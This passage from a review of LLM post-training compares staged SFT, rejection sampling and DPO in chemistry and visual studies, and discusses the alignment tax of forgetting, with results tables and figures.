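| Training | 8B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 26.3 |
| Stage 1 | 31.0 | 79.0 |
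| Stages 1 and 2 | 38.9 | 79.3 |
| Stages 1, 2 and 3 | 42.8 | 79.6 |
| Stages 1 and 3 | 37.1 | 78.8 |

Skipping rejection sampling lowered the 8B model's score by 5.7 points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 6.9). DPO had only 7% fewer preference pairs without stage 2, so a shortage of pairs doesn't explain the drop. However, the full recipe gave the model more training. Stage 2 took 46.3 GPU-hours, compared with 20.4 for DPO, and the researchers didn't test whether using that time for a second round of DPO would have worked just as well.

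The table also shows that, from the same starting point, rejection-sampling fine-tuning alone brought the 8B model to 38.9% and DPO alone brought it to 37.1%. Part of DPO's gain may come from a loose scoring rule that accepted answers even when the model hadn't finished its reasoning section. Under a stricter rule, the full recipe scored 34.9% and the recipe without stage 2 scored 31.5%, so rejection sampling still helped. But adding DPO after it no longer made a measurable difference (34.5% to 34.9%).

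Skipping stage 2 lowered the 27B model's score by 0.8 points, which is barely distinguishable from noise. After stage 1, 85.8% of the answers this model sampled for the training reactions were already correct, against 16.6% for the 8B model, so selecting correct answers could add little. The difference was small even though the researchers had changed stage 2 for the 27B model to favor reactions it solved only some of the time, and had supplied the recorded product for the few it never solved. They suggest measuring the failure rate on the training set after the first SFT stage to decide whether further training is worthwhile.

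The later stages mostly made even the 8B model more reliable on reactions it could already solve. Between stages 1 and 3, its single-answer accuracy in repeated sampling rose by about 13 points, but the share of reactions it solved at least once in nine attempts rose by only about 4 points. The researchers used only one task, and they trained each configuration once, so their confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs.

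The other test, from Huawei, is *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026). It compared plain DPO, DPO with an added SFT term, and SFT on the chosen answers followed by DPO, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that takes images and text. The preference pairs came from a public dataset built for a different family of models, so they were far from the policy's own outputs.

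SFT followed by DPO was the most stable, with the lowest final loss and the highest share of pairs on which the policy favored the chosen answer. Plain DPO converged slowly. With the SFT term, the loss fell quickly, slowed down and then fell faster again, which the researchers interpret as the model adapting to the dataset's format before it could learn the preferences. The result supports Xu and colleagues' account of DPO, but it is weak evidence about rejection sampling because the SFT answers came from the dataset instead of the model's own best-of-n samples. The researchers also compare the three arrangements only on training measures, and a model that has already trained on the chosen answers may distinguish them from the rejected ones more easily for that reason alone.

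In another experiment, Yu and colleagues kept DPO and changed only how they selected pairs from the model's own answers. When they selected by whether the final answer was correct, the average over three visual benchmarks fell from 81.1 to 75.8. When a judge model scored each answer against a checklist written for that question, the average rose to 82.7. Selecting by final answer had worked well in the chemistry study, but there the answer was an exact molecule, which is hard to get right by luck. A question about a diagram or chart often has a short answer that the model can reach through faulty reasoning.

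### Which methods make a model forget?

Training a model for human preferences can weaken abilities it learned earlier, a loss known as the alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied this loss mainly with rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They ran SFT on OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained it in rounds on the best of n answers to prompts from HH-RLHF. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation from French steadily worsened, while commonsense question answering improved at first and then declined.

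Lin and colleagues also ran PPO and DPO, and report that DPO caused less forgetting than the other methods. Forgetting grew with reward, so a method can appear to cause less of it simply because it has changed the model less. A fair comparison therefore requires models with the same reward.

Stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, and training only low-rank adapters all reduced forgetting, but they also reduced the reward. Averaging the weights of the models from before and after preference training gave the best trade-off. It usually beat mixing pretraining data back in, even with four times as much of that data as preference data. A version that averages different layers in different proportions also improved Zephyr, a model trained with DPO, raising its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. So Zephyr had also lost some ability during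 DPO, and averaging recovered part of it without making the chat answers worse.

Ivison and colleagues found the opposite for DPO on coding. Their DPO models scored lower than the SFT model on three of the five datasets, by up to 6.1 points with Nectar, while their PPO models didn't on any. On the factual benchmark, all the DPO and PPO models scored within a point of the SFT model. DPO may have done worse at coding because it trained on other models' answers, mostly to general chat prompts, while PPO trained on the model's own answers under a KL penalty. The two studies used different models, tasks and data, so they don't show which method generally causes the most forgetting.

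The chemistry study shows that a later stage can also undo the gains of an earlier one. Rejection sampling raised the 8B model's accuracy on oxidation reactions by 16.3 points, and DPO then lowered it by 20.0, although the test set contained only 55 such reactions. DPO also made the model easier to talk out of its answers. When the researchers told each version that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, the rejection-sampled model lost 4.1 points of accuracy and the DPO model lost 9.2.
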